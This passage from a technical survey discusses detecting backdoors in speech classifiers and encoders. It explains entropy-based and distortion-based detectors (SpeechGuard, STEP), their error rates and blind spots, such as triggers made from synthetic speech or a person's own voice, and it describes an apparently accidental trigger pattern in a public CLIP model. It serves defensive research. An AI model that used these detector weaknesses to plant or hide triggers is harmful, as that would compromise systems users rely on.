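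Both methods check inputs while the system is running, so they can't certify a checkpoint in advance. *BackdoorIDS* describes an earlier method, DECREE, that examines the encoder itself. DECREE searches for a trigger and treats an unusually small one as a sign of a backdoor, but it needs some of the encoder's training data. *Assimilation Matters* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) addresses the downloader's question of whether a model fine-tuned by an untrusted party contains a backdoor, but its method is for models that combine images and text. There seems to be no published test of any encoder-level detector on speech.

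### Detectors tried on speech

The detectors that researchers have tried on speech work on finished classifiers. Xin and Lv (2026), in *SpeechGuard*, mix each incoming command with several other sounds, at a controlled volume, and see how uncertain the model becomes. They measure this by the average entropy

$$H = \frac{H_1 + H_2 + \cdots + H_K}{K}, \qquad H_k = \sum_{c} p_k(c)\, \log_2 \frac{1}{p_k(c)}$$

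where $K$ is the number of mixtures and $p_k(c)$ is the probability the model gives to command $c$ when it hears mixture $k$. With ten possible commands, $H$ is 3.32 bits if the model has no idea and zero if it is certain every time. A trigger that forces one answer keeps the model certain even when the mixing has buried the command, so a low value is suspicious. The method then tries to filter the trigger out, on the assumption that it mostly occupies different frequencies from the speech. A snippet of synthetic speech, or a person's own voice, breaks that assumption.

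Mixing in other sounds destroys some triggers. *STEP* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests each recording in two ways. The first test distorts the recording heavily enough to lose the words, and it is suspicious if the label stays the same. The second distorts it so mildly that the words survive, and it is suspicious if the label changes. The method needs only the model's final label and some clean recordings for reference.

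The equal error rate averaged 4.54 percent over seven attacks, meaning that the detector missed that share of triggers and wrongly flagged the same share of clean inputs. In the earlier example with 100 triggers among 100,000 inputs, it would catch about 95 triggers and raise around 4,500 false alarms, which is a lot of recordings to listen to. That is a quarter of the false alarms for *BackdoorIDS*, though the two were tested on different kinds of data.

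Wang, Chen and colleagues evaluated the test on classification, where a label either changes or doesn't. Almost any distortion can change one word of a transcript, so the test would need a new definition of "change" before it could protect transcription.

### A backdoor that nobody planted

All the backdoored speech checkpoints described so far come from research experiments. These experiments show what an attacker could do, but not how often anyone does it.

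A case closer to real use involves a public version of CLIP, an encoder that matches images with captions. According to documentation that Ecosyste.ms hosts for a detection tool, the tool's developers recovered a pattern from public training data. When the pattern is pasted onto ordinary photographs, CLIP should choose a caption about a birthday cake with number-shaped candles 98.8 percent of the time. The pattern appears to have got into the data by accident, and neither a signature nor a check on the publisher's honesty would have caught it. Speech models that learn from scraped audio could pick up similar associations in the same way. Whisper sometimes writes "thanks for watching" when nobody is speaking, probably because of video transcripts in its training data, although no single sound is known to produce the phrase reliably.
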